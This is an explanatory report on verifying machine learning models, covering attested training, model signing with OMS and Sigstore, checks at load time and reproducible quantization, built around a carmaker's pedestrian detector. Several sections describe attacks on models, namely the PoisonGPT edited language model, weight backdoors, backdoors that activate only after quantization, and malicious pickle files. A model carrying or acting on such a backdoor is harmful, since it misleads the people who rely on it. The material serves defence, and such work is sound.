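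The first case study fine-tuned BERT, a language model, and followed it through to deployment. The client worked with both the PyTorch and TensorFlow training frameworks without changes to the existing infrastructure. The second case study fine-tuned the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. Each training example consisted of a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one. The study recorded the settings and progress of versions based on two language models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B.

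Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. For a detector that trains for a week, that would be at most about thirteen hours. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary. They base their security analysis on the design and don't report any attempts to attack the prototype.

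The bigger limitation for the carmaker is that TDX protects the main processor, but the detector trains on GPUs. Atlas protects the data on its way to the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues leave broader GPU attestation and training across several machines to future work. For now, such a record would be strong evidence of what the main processor sent to the GPU, but weaker evidence of what the GPU did with it.

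### Combining lineage records with attestation

Many machine learning teams already record which data and settings went into each model, using tools such as MLflow. These lineage records are usually unsigned, so anyone with access to the database can edit them. At a conference in October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, presented a way to connect lineage records with hardware attestation. Their adapters take events from MLflow and OpenLineage, a common format for lineage records, and put them into signed tokens that follow the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation (RATS). The system uses SLSA and Sigstore for the finished models. It can hold back a model until its attestations pass verification, and it detects stages that are unverified or ran in the wrong order.

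This approach suits a carmaker that has kept lineage records for years and doesn't want to replace its tools. The signed token would show which machine reported that release 1.1 used a certain dataset, and what software that machine was running. If an engineer's script had given MLflow the wrong dataset name, the token would include that wrong name.

Different tools will need to read such tokens in the same way. The IETF's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, a draft from February 2026, defines standard fields for the integrity of a model's weights and the origin of its training data.

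*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a broader proposal, an Internet-Draft dated 31 March that expires on 2 October. Sharif, who works at a security company, describes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. The data record contains the root hash of a Merkle tree over all the documents. The weights record contains a hash of the data record, and further records cover quantization and deployment. An auditor can start with a single answer and work backwards through the chain.

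The signer simply fills in a field to link the weights to the data, and the draft doesn't require proof that the training took place. The carmaker in the umbrella example could enter the hash of the corrected dataset's record, sign the result and pass every check. The chain would still be useful, because the carmaker couldn't later deny making that specific, signed claim. The draft also specifies 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures and leaves post-quantum ones for a future version, which looks like the wrong order after the warnings of December 2026.

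### Physical access to the hardware

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on TEEs. The Atlas threat model excludes such attacks, along with those that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. If someone with physical access to a server can extract its attestation key, they can sign a statement that names approved software but describes a training run that never happened, and the signature will verify.

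This is a serious problem when the machine's owner is also the suspect. A carmaker that trains on its own servers can open them whenever it likes. A TEE is still useful if the investigator is worried only about remote intruders or careless administrators, but if the investigator suspects the carmaker, the machine should be in a building the carmaker doesn't control. Renting from a cloud provider would help, because the carmaker would then need someone at the provider to help it open the machine, and the provider has its own reputation to protect.

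The investigator also has to know when an attack became possible. If the manufacturer revokes a processor's key in 2030, the record of a 2027 training run may still be genuine, but its signature alone can't rule out a later forgery. A timestamp from an independent log would at least show that the record existed in 2027. The carmaker should therefore log each record as soon as training ends, and keep checkpoints from the same run so that someone can repeat a few segments if the hardware's signature is no longer trusted.

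### What a perfect link would show

Suppose the carmaker had a flawless proof that a particular dataset produced its detector. The investigator would learn that the engineers had used the faulty labels, and could reject the corrected manifest. But the proof would be just as valid if nobody had noticed the missing boxes, because it would establish only that the detector learned from these 2 million images. It would not show whether the labels were right or whether the images included enough people with umbrellas at night.

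A proof also covers only the training it describes. If the detector started from another model's weights, Jia and colleagues require a separate log of that model's training, and another for any earlier model it was built from. If a supplier kept no log, the record would be incomplete.

The link does show the investigator where to look. To find out whether the missing boxes contributed to the accident, someone would have to restore them, retrain the detector several times, and compare how often the old and new versions miss pedestrians with umbrellas.

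## Signing model weights (from 2023)

Even if the carmaker documents its training well, the records apply to only one set of weights, which someone could replace between the training server and the factory. Ordinary signing tools work well for a single program, but a model is usually a folder of weights, settings and sometimes code. It may take up hundreds of gigabytes and pass through several companies before anyone runs it. Google and other companies have been developing a signature format for such folders since 2023.

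### From proposal to specification

In October 2023, Google proposed signing models with Sigstore, which ties a signature to a login identity instead of a long-lived key. Google wanted to make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable. PoisonGPT was a demonstration in which a security company edited an open language model to name the wrong first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the original developer's name with one letter missing. Google argued that such a model would either fail verification or have a signature that led back to the attacker. But a user who overlooked the misspelled developer name might well miss the same misspelling in the signer's name.

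The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing library in April 2025. Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, including when another team uses the model as a starting point for its own. According to Google (2025), users can then trust the model, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That condition is hard to guarantee, as the SolarWinds attack showed for ordinary software.

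In June 2025, the group published the format as the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification so that other tools could produce and read the same signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as suitable for any type and size of model, and leaves signed details such as training data and hardware for later.

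### Inside the signature file

The carmaker's release folder contains the detector's 100 MB weights file, its preprocessing settings and its braking thresholds. Signing the folder adds one file, model.sig, which has four layers.

| Layer | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The path and hash of every file | Reveals any change to the folder |
| In-toto statement | The manifest and a label that marks it as a model signature | Lets existing attestation tools read it |
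| Signed envelope | The statement and the signature over it | Keeps the two together |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope, plus a public key, certificates or a log entry | Gives the verifier the material for checking the signature |

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why the format has one signature for the whole list. If the carmaker signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from release 1.1 with the thresholds from release 1.0, and every signature would verify. Packing everything into one large file would prevent this, but users would have to download and hash the whole package to check any part of it.

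Descriptions of the statement differ on what its subject is. In securesign's *Model Transparency*, a copy of the library's documentation, the subjects are the individual files. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, project contributor ralphbean describes the subject as a single root hash for the whole model. A root hash is more convenient because test reports and build records can use it to refer to the model.

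The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, considered other formats for the manifest, including C2PA's and SPDX, a standard for listing software components. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) concludes that these formats do more than signing requires. It also favours a separate signature file, because putting the signature inside the model would require changing every model format.

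Publishers often split a large model's weights into several files, each of which gets its own entry in the manifest. The library can also divide a single file into shards, 1 GB each by default, and hash them in parallel, so a 140 GB file would have 140 entries. The detector needs no sharding. Sigstore reported that an early version of the library took about a second to sign YOLOP, a 215 MB model for interpreting road scenes, and another second to verify it.

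### Choosing a key

OMS lets the signer use a bare key pair, a certificate or a Sigstore identity. With a bare key, the recipient has to get the public key through a trusted channel. A certificate can come from the company's own certification authority, which some companies already have for their other software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using a Sigstore identity by default, partly because a company can watch the public log for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

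The carmaker would probably do better with a certificate, because its factories may have no internet connection and a public log could reveal unreleased projects. Version 1.1 of the library can use a key stored in a hardware security module (HSM) or a private copy of Sigstore. However, the HSM key must use an elliptic curve, and the sample key in the documentation uses a 256-bit curve, the kind that came into doubt in December 2026.

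The published command for checking certificates specifies a trusted root but not a particular signer. The carmaker should therefore set up a root used only for detector releases. Otherwise, the team that signs the entertainment system's software could also sign a detector that the factory would accept.

### Signing and verifying the detector

1. When training ends, the training server hashes every file in the release folder and builds the manifest.
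2. The HSM signs the statement, and the server writes model.sig.
3. The factory receives the folder and checks the signature, using a root certificate that it installed in advance.
4. The factory hashes the files it received and compares them with the signed manifest.
5. If every entry matches, the factory accepts the release.

The 25 MB quantized file needs its own signature because none of these steps would link it to the 100 MB file. Verification would respond to changes in the folder as follows.

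| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One weight changes | Fails, because the file's hash differs |
| The thresholds file disappears | Fails, because the manifest lists a missing file |
| Someone renames the weights file | Fails, because the manifest includes its path |
| Someone adds a script | Fails, unless the verifier ignores that path or all unsigned files |
| Someone substitutes release 1.0 with its original signature | Passes, if the same signer approved both |
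| An attacker alters the weights and signs the folder again | Passes if the verifier accepts any signer; fails if it requires the carmaker's |

Red Hat tested the second case by deleting a settings file from one of IBM's Granite language models, and the library reported a signature mismatch.

The library ignores Git's own files by default, because they change without affecting the model. Since version 1.1, the signature records which files the signer ignored, and the verifier can skip the same ones. Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore any file that isn't in the manifest. The option is useful if a model hub (a site that hosts models) adds a description page, but dangerous if the detection program runs any script it finds in the folder. If the carmaker uses this option, it should copy only the signed files into the car.

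For Sigstore signatures, the verifier must specify the signer's identity and the login service that verified it. The library's developers provide no default because no signer would be right for everyone. As with software packages, the verifier must get the expected identity from a trusted source, not the model's download page.

Version 1.0 of the command-line tool also had a serious bug. When a check failed, the tool reported that verification had passed and returned the success code. An automated factory script that relied on that code would have accepted a backdoored detector. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. The carmaker should test its setup with a deliberately altered folder regularly and after each tool update.

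Verification can also fail for harmless reasons. IBM's *Signature verification* tells Granite users to download the full weights with Git LFS before verifying them, because Git may otherwise leave small pointer files in their place. IBM still calls its model signatures experimental.

### NVIDIA, Kaggle and Hugging Face

NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that all of these models are signed and that NGC was the first major hub with signed models. In describing its development process, however, NVIDIA says only that it has "started signing" models and that full coverage is the eventual goal. The two statements may date from different times, or the second may include models from other companies.

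NVIDIA's catalogue marks signed models with a badge. NVIDIA demonstrates how to verify one using DashCamNet, an object detector for dashboard cameras. It signs each model just before publishing it, so the signature wouldn't show whether the model was changed between training and publication. CoSAI recommends signing models both at training and at publication.

NVIDIA also supplies ready-made containers, packages that include a model and the software to run it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, these containers automatically compare checksums of the files they download, but users have to verify the signature separately. Following its instructions, they look up the exact version, download a second copy of the model and check that copy. They still have to make sure that the container runs the same files.

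Under the instructions, the user also downloads NVIDIA's certificate from the same service as the model and signature, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A carmaker should obtain the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through a separate channel and keep its own copy.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, tested a simpler way for publishers to sign models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. The site then verifies the signature and displays the result. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, but anyone who takes over an account can sign models under its identity.

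According to ralphbean, Hugging Face, the largest public hub, did not sign the models it received as of late 2025, though the project hoped to persuade it to. Publishers can place an OMS signature beside their models, as IBM does. Hugging Face also lets publishers sign Git commits, and it scans uploads for malware. A signed commit shows who submitted a version, but a user who copies the folder without its Git history loses that evidence.

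### Verification when a server loads the model

The carmaker may also run a much larger model on its own servers, for example to suggest boxes for annotators to correct. An attacker who replaced this model could leave pedestrians with umbrellas out of thousands of training labels, so the servers need to check the model before they run it.

Companies often run such models on Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across a group of servers. KServe, an add-on for Kubernetes, starts extra copies of a model when demand rises. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) compares three ways of delivering the weights to each new copy. One downloads loose files from online storage, and the other two package the model as a container image, which the server can keep and reuse.

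Kliukovkin used test files of 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of language models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. A single rented server ran each test ten times, or five times for the largest file. With the 140 GB file, adding a copy took 11.7 seconds if the server already held the container image, and 40.7 minutes if it had to download the file from storage. The first delivery of an image took about twice as long as a plain download, because the server wrote the image to disk before unpacking it.

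A separate test measured the cost of computing a SHA-256 hash of the downloaded files.

| Size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download took almost no extra time because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing the 140 GB file afterwards added 53.4%, or about 20 minutes. The file was too big for the server's 32 GB of memory, so it had to be read back from disk, which takes about 18 minutes at the disk's rated speed of 125 MiB per second. A faster disk would shorten this step, but hashing during the download would still make more sense. The test didn't include checking a signature or contacting Sigstore.

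The study's main security finding is that when a model is stored as loose files, the check has to happen in KServe's own download program, which handles every byte. Kubernetes can apply rules before it starts a program, but at that point it has only the model's address. If the address is a container image's digest, the server will fetch exactly that image, and a rule can require a signature on it. If the address points to loose files, KServe downloads them after Kubernetes has applied its rules, and the files may have changed by then.

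Kliukovkin has proposed adding OMS checks there, but KServe's developers had not adopted the proposal when the study appeared in July 2026. A company could pin a model's exact digest or require a signature from a named signer. Requiring only a signature would let an attacker who controlled the storage substitute an older model, or a different one from the same signer. The proposed rules therefore also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version.

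Under the proposal, a company could either block a model that fails the check or only issue a warning. Blocking also has to apply when the signature is missing or the verification program crashes, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by deleting model.sig. Kliukovkin accepts that this lets an attacker with access to the storage stop new copies of the model from starting. For the carmaker's labelling model, a stoppage is clearly better than running an altered model, since annotators can draw boxes by hand for a day. Warnings don't protect a company, but they are useful while it is still adding signatures to its older models.

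Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early version of a tool that blocks unverified models by checking each model before the main program starts. The check runs only for programs that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so if an engineer forgets the label, the model goes unchecked and no error appears. The carmaker would need a separate rule that rejects unlabelled programs.

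### Checking weights on the graphics processor

An attacker with access to the server's memory could still alter the weights after they pass a check and before they reach the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU itself, as Sentry does. If a model is too big for the GPU's memory, the GPU can hash it one chunk at a time.

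Spoczynski and Melara say that this cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The gain depends on how quickly the weights arrive. The connection they describe between the main processor and the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so moving 100 GB takes at least three seconds. Reading the same model from the disk in Kliukovkin's study would take almost 13 minutes, so a faster hash would hardly help. GPU hashing is most useful when the weights are already in fast memory and the company wants to check them repeatedly.

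The sample code still allows tampering that the design should prevent. It reads the model file, hashes the contents on the GPU, and then opens the file again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. It would be safer to run the same copy that was hashed. Spoczynski and Melara also want the hardware to sign a statement that the check took place, but this depends on future Intel technology for connecting GPUs to protected memory.

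### From a bare signature to signed metadata

CoSAI defines three levels of maturity for companies that sign models. At the first, the company signs the model as a set of files. At the second, it links signatures into a chain, so that the model's record identifies its dataset and any earlier model it started from. At the third, signed records also describe the training process and test results, and software uses them to decide whether a model may run.

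A third-level record might state that the detector missed 2% of pedestrians on a test set identified by its digest. The factory could reject any release without such a record, or with a miss rate above 2%. The reported miss rate could still be wrong. CoSAI recommends that recipients decide which signers to trust for each claim and withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false.

CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing and tracing models makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A carmaker's signature on its pedestrian detector could help clear the company if an attacker altered the detector after its release, but it would also help prove that the company released a faulty detector, such as one that misses people with umbrellas.

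An AI bill of materials provides part of the information for the higher levels. It lists what went into a model, such as datasets, earlier models and software packages. Two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, which has a version for machine learning. The detector's bill of materials would list the digest of the image manifest, the PyTorch version and the image-resizing library. If researchers later found malicious code in that library, a search of these lists would find the affected detectors, except any whose engineers had not listed it.

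In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean says the bill of materials should have its own signature. Suppose the carmaker kept all its signed records in one file and included that file's hash in the model's manifest. If the test team added a result a month later, the file's hash would change and the detector would fail verification. With separate signatures, each team can add records without affecting the others. But someone can also delete an unfavourable record without invalidating the model's signature, so the factory's rules have to list the required records and who must sign them.

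*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a checkpoint that would apply such rules before a model entered a company's systems. It would read the signatures and a CycloneDX bill of materials, scan the files, and allow, block or quarantine the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code. The checkpoint quarantines it until someone converts it to a safer format or supplies the missing evidence. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they plan to measure how often it holds up harmless models. Engineers would soon look for ways around a checkpoint that did so every day.

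### Why signed models still need scanning

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. Python's pickle format, which many developers have used to save weights, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. An attacker can add an instruction that downloads malware or copies passwords. If the attacker does this before the publisher signs the file, the signature will still verify, and the added instruction will run when someone loads the model.

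HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS format, makes the same point. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, compares signed models with the SolarWinds updates, whose valid signatures helped the backdoor go unnoticed for months. Scanning checks a file for malicious code, and signing lets a recipient confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was scanned. The advice is sound, although HiddenLayer has an interest in it because it sells a model scanner.

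The carmaker should scan a bought model before anyone loads it, on a machine without access to the carmaker's signing keys. It can then sign the scan result together with the model's digest and the scanner's version. When a better scanner comes out, the carmaker can rescan the archived file without changing the original signature. Storing weights in the safetensors format removes much of the risk, because the file contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The model's folder may still contain scripts, which need their own scan.

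Scanners are much less useful against a backdoor in the weights themselves. If an attacker had trained the detector to ignore anyone carrying a red umbrella, its file would contain 25 million ordinary-looking numbers and no suspicious instructions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis can't fully detect such changes, and testing with the carmaker's usual images probably wouldn't reveal them either.

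## Quantized and compiled models that differ from the signed weights (from 2024)

The carmaker can scan and sign the detector's 100 MB weights file, but the car's camera computer never loads that file. It runs a device binary, a smaller program that engineers produce from the weights in several steps. Each step changes the bytes, so the signature on the weights file does not cover the output.

### From 32-bit weights to a device binary

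The carmaker trained the detector in PyTorch, which doesn't suit the camera computer. Its engineers convert the model in three steps.

1. An exporter rewrites the network in ONNX, an open format that many tools can read. The file lists the network's operations, shows how data passes between them and holds the weights, but omits anything that only training needs. It is still about 100 MB.
2. A quantizer rounds each weight to one of 256 levels. If the levels are 1/127 apart, for example, a weight of 0.1234 becomes level 16, which stands for about 0.1260. The file shrinks to 25 MB.
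3. A hardware compiler merges operations, picks a routine for each one and writes a binary for a particular chip.

Exporting a model to another format changes the file's digest even if every weight keeps its value, because the new format arranges the data differently. Engineers can instead hash each layer's weights separately and compare the hashes with those of the original. This fails if the exporter merges two layers and computes new weights for the combined layer.

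The quantizer also needs levels for the intermediate values that the network computes from each image. The engineers run a few hundred calibration images through the network to see how large these values get. If the largest value is 10, they might set the levels to run from 0 to 10. If glare from headlights later produces a value of 14, the detector will treat it as 10. A calibration set without night images could therefore weaken the detector at night, even though nobody changed its weights.

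The compiler may change the numbers again. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes deployment tools that quantize some operations on the fly to suit an accelerator chip, so engineers may not know the exact precision of the model they ship. Some compilers, including NVIDIA's TensorRT, time several routines on the chip and keep the fastest, so two runs may pick different ones. By contrast, *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that compiling the same network twice for Apple's M1 chip at the lowest optimisation setting gave two programs whose outputs matched to the last bit.

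| Step | Result | What the carmaker has to record, besides the previous file |
|---|---|---|
| Export | ONNX file, about 100 MB | Exporter and ONNX versions, export settings |
| Quantization | 8-bit file, 25 MB | Quantizer version and how it was compiled, precision of each layer, calibration images and the ranges found with them, type of processor |
| Compilation | Device binary | Compiler version and options, mathematical libraries, target chip, routines chosen |

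Objective IMP-04 in EASA's Issue 02 asks developers to identify every transformation after training, validate its effect on the model, and identify the tools and hardware that performed it. *MemVanta* (2026), a study of running language models on ordinary processors, points out that "same model" is insufficient when several conversions exist, and recommends recording the exact file name, size, digest, quantization and source.

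### Reproducible builds

Compiled software has a similar problem, because a user can't tell by looking at a program whether it came from the published source code. Reproducible builds solve this by ensuring that anyone who compiles the same source in the recorded environment gets identical bytes. An outsider can then recompile the program and compare digests.

Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, pass tests of this kind, which build each package twice in deliberately different environments. Programmers achieved this by removing details that vary between builds, such as dates and folder names, and recording the compiler and other tools used for each build.

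To verify a quantized model by re-derivation, an outsider repeats the conversion and checks that the digest matches. Liu and Tsai tested how often outsiders could do this with language models that people actually download.

### 198 popular language models

The study covers GGUF, a file format for language models that people run on their own computers with the free program llama.cpp. Developers usually release models with 16-bit weights. Another publisher often quantizes the weights, typically to about 4 bits each, and users download the smaller file.

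In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no model weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each and checked whether an outsider could obtain four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantizer
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one (it holds statistics from running the model on sample text, which the quantizer uses to decide which weights need the most accuracy)
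- the build environment, such as the compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings

None of the 198 repositories provided all four. For 148, outsiders could get both the weights and any importance matrix. This count is lenient because it accepts the public weights of whatever base model the publisher names, and fine-tuning changes those weights. Only 111 met a stricter rule that the repository itself must include a full-precision file.

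No model card, the description that accompanies a model, fully described the build environment. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release and one listed some build settings, but none named a compiler or the type of processor that did the conversion.

The result was zero partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a publisher could have passed only by describing it elsewhere. The result shows that publishers don't record enough for outsiders to check a file and explain a mismatch. Someone might still be able to reproduce the files, and Liu and Tsai went on to try.

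### Two missing settings

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. All four belong to one publisher, known as bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced only one file. They then supplied two settings that the cards omit.

The label "Q4_K_M" suggests 4 bits per weight, but the publisher stored some layers at higher precision. Liu and Tsai read each layer's actual precision from the header of the published file.

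The other is floating-point contraction, which determines whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after each operation, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it contracts the two operations into one, it subtracts from the exact product, 5.6088, and gets 0.0088. llama.cpp's 4-bit formats divide weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, and the quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the quantizer picks, and therefore the stored weights.

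With both settings, Liu and Tsai reproduced the numerical content of seven of the eight files on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs, and five on arm64, the kind in phones and recent Macs.

| Model and format | Model card alone | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, 4-bit | None of 3 | All 3 | All 3 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 and 2 billion, 8-bit | Neither | Both | Neither |
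| Qwen3.5, 4 billion, 8-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, 8-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, 4-bit | No | No | No |

The two 8-bit files that failed only on arm64 each had one tensor (a block of layer data) with different bytes. The bytes differed only in runs of zeros, which the two processors encoded differently, so the numerical values were the same. The file that failed everywhere came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapted its quantizing code to the processor it was compiled on. None of six configurations matched the published file.

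Two further tests gave similar results. The publisher offered 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen model. Liu and Tsai reproduced none from the named format alone, but all 23 once they knew each layer's precision. For the 4-bit file of an IBM Granite model, knowing each layer's precision raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363.

Recomputing the importance matrix from the same weights and sample text gave values that typically differed from the published ones by about 0.0055%, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The carmaker should therefore archive and sign the ranges it found during calibration as well as the calibration images. Otherwise, someone repeating the conversion on a different computer may get a different detector.

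In a separate test, turning contraction off removed the remaining differences between x86 and arm64 processors. All four formats then matched, whereas three had differed with the default settings. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 0.06%, from 10.744 to 10.750. That is within the margin of error, although Liu and Tsai measured it on only one model and one collection of text. Another developer had found the cause of the processor differences and proposed the setting to llama.cpp in July 2026, but the project had not adopted it by September.

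The trial covered only language models quantized on ordinary processors, and all the files came from one unusually open publisher, so the carmaker can't assume that its own quantizer needs only one extra setting. It can easily check by converting the detector on two different computers and comparing the digests before it approves the tools.

### Why a mismatch has to mean something

If honest conversions can differ, an outsider who gets a different digest can't tell an attack from a rounding difference. Liu and Tsai tried to distinguish them by the size of the changes, since contraction usually moves a weight much less than a deliberate edit. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, their method could miss up to about 2 million small, randomly placed edits if the outsider didn't know the build environment. It also missed a few carefully chosen edits that changed the model's answer to a question.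 An exact match rules out such edits because any edit changes the digest.

Checking a random sample doesn't work well either. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks and the outsider re-derives k of them, the chance of finding an alteration is at least

1 − e^(−km/N).

A language model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. The outsider would have to re-derive roughly 810,000 of them to have a 95% chance of catching an attack on 100 blocks, and more for a smaller attack, so repeating the whole conversion is simpler.

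### Signing the quantized file

Suppose the carmaker hires a contractor to convert the detector. The carmaker signs the 100 MB file and the contractor signs the 25 MB one, perhaps both in the model signature format that Google and others developed. If an intruder on the contractor's computer makes the quantized detector ignore people with umbrellas, both signatures will still verify. The contractor's signature proves who published the 25 MB file, but neither signature shows that it was made from the file the carmaker signed.

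A publisher can reduce the risk by converting its own models. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated system that converts, tests and publishes the company's Granite models as GGUF files. IBM is then responsible for both the original and converted models, but customers still need the conversion's inputs to check it.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest of the conversion's inputs: the digest of the source weights, the precision settings, the calibration data, the build environment and other components such as the tokenizer. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. Users could then rely on those results without repeating the conversion. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file if the same inputs always produce the same output.

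The existing formats can hold such records but don't require all of them. For example, the Internet-Draft on model lifecycles includes a digest of the quantizer, which identifies the program but doesn't specify how to compile an equivalent one.

The carmaker can write its own requirement into the contract. Anyone doing the rebuild would need access to the detector's secret weights, so the carmaker would probably appoint one testing laboratory instead of inviting the public.

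### Models that behave differently once quantized

Even a perfect re-derivation would not reveal a problem already in the full-precision weights. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that an attacker could prepare an image classifier that worked normally at full precision and misbehaved only after quantization. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended the finding to language models, and *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the more complex GGUF formats.

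This matters because users often judge a model by tests that someone ran on the full-precision version, then quantize it themselves. If the carmaker bought a pedestrian detector prepared in this way, it might pass every test at full precision (100 MB) but fail to detect certain people once quantized to 25 MB. The quantizer would have worked correctly, so a rebuilder who repeated the conversion would get the same digest and report a match.

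The attack may not be easy to carry out. Liu and Tsai ran the published code from *Mind the Gap* on a small model and didn't get a working attack, but they call the attempt preliminary. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes a way to repair suspect models without retraining from scratch, by adjusting the full-precision weights so that quantization no longer triggers the bad behaviour. The adjusted weights are a new model, so the carmaker would have to give them a new digest and repeat its tests.

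*Exploiting LLM Quantization* recommends the more basic precaution of testing the quantized version. Such tests would reveal a general loss of accuracy but could miss a backdoor.

### Testing the device binary

The carmaker could run all 50,000 test images through the device binary on the camera computer and accept the binary if the miss rate is still below 2%. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) takes this approach for aircraft, treating the converted model as a black box and measuring its performance directly, because conversion can slightly change the model.

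Under EASA's Issue 02, besides running the test data through both models, developers should explain any difference in performance (IMP-08), check that no transformation has harmed the properties they want to preserve (IMP-06), and test the converted model with noisy inputs and in adverse conditions (IMP-09 and IMP-10). They should also analyse the differences between the computers used for training and those used to verify the converted model, unless they run the complete verification on the target hardware. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour, they should return to the learning stage to deal with it.

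Testing on the actual hardware matters because the same model can give different results on different systems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a language model's answers, and sometimes its accuracy, changed with the number and type of GPUs and the number of requests processed at once. *EigenAI* (2026) traces such differences to the chips, mathematical libraries and software that runs the model, and concludes that exact repeatability requires keeping to one chip architecture. Quantizing weights to integers doesn't always make results repeatable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), some models with integer weights gave different results on repeated runs because of the routines that converted those weights back to floating-point numbers.

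A full set of tests takes time, so engineers may prefer to prove that the conversion changed too little to matter. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, set out a method. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, rely on a simple inequality. If f is the correct answer, f₁ the trained model's answer and f₂ the converted model's, then

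|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

Suppose the detector must place each box edge within 10 pixels of the correct position, and the original model's worst error in testing is 8.5 pixels. Conversion can then move the edges by up to 1.5 pixels and still meet the requirement on those images. For missed pedestrians, the engineers can count those whose original scores were just above the braking threshold. Release 1.1 brakes for scores above 0.5, so if conversion changes scores by at most 0.01, only pedestrians who originally scored between 0.50 and 0.51 can become new misses.

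Valot and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which a converted model can replicate the original:

- Level 0 fixes the mathematical formulas.
- Level 1 also fixes the number format, such as 32-bit or 8-bit, and what happens when a result is too large for it.
- Level 2 also fixes the order of every addition and multiplication.
- Level 3 also fixes how the hardware rounds, including whether it contracts operations, and gives identical outputs.

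Higher levels allow less difference between the two models but take more work to reach. The 25 MB detector can't match the 32-bit original beyond level 0, because the number format has changed. The carmaker could still specify the 8-bit model down to level 3 and require the device binary to match it exactly, which would leave the compiler no choices that could affect the result.

### Comparing re-derivation, an attested converter and tests

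If a converter doesn't produce the same output every time, the carmaker could run it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a record of the program and its input and output files. Liu and Tsai see this as a fallback, particularly for quantizers that run on GPUs. They note that the record would show that an approved quantizer had processed the declared inputs, but not that its method was correct.

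| Problem | Re-derivation | Attested converter | Tests on the device binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the converted file | Detects any change, if the conversion repeats exactly | Detects it, if the TEE is secure | Detects it only if the change affects the test results |
| The approved converter has a bug | Misses it if both runs use that converter | Misses it | Detects it only if it affects the test results |
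| The original behaves badly once quantized | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if a test triggers the behaviour |
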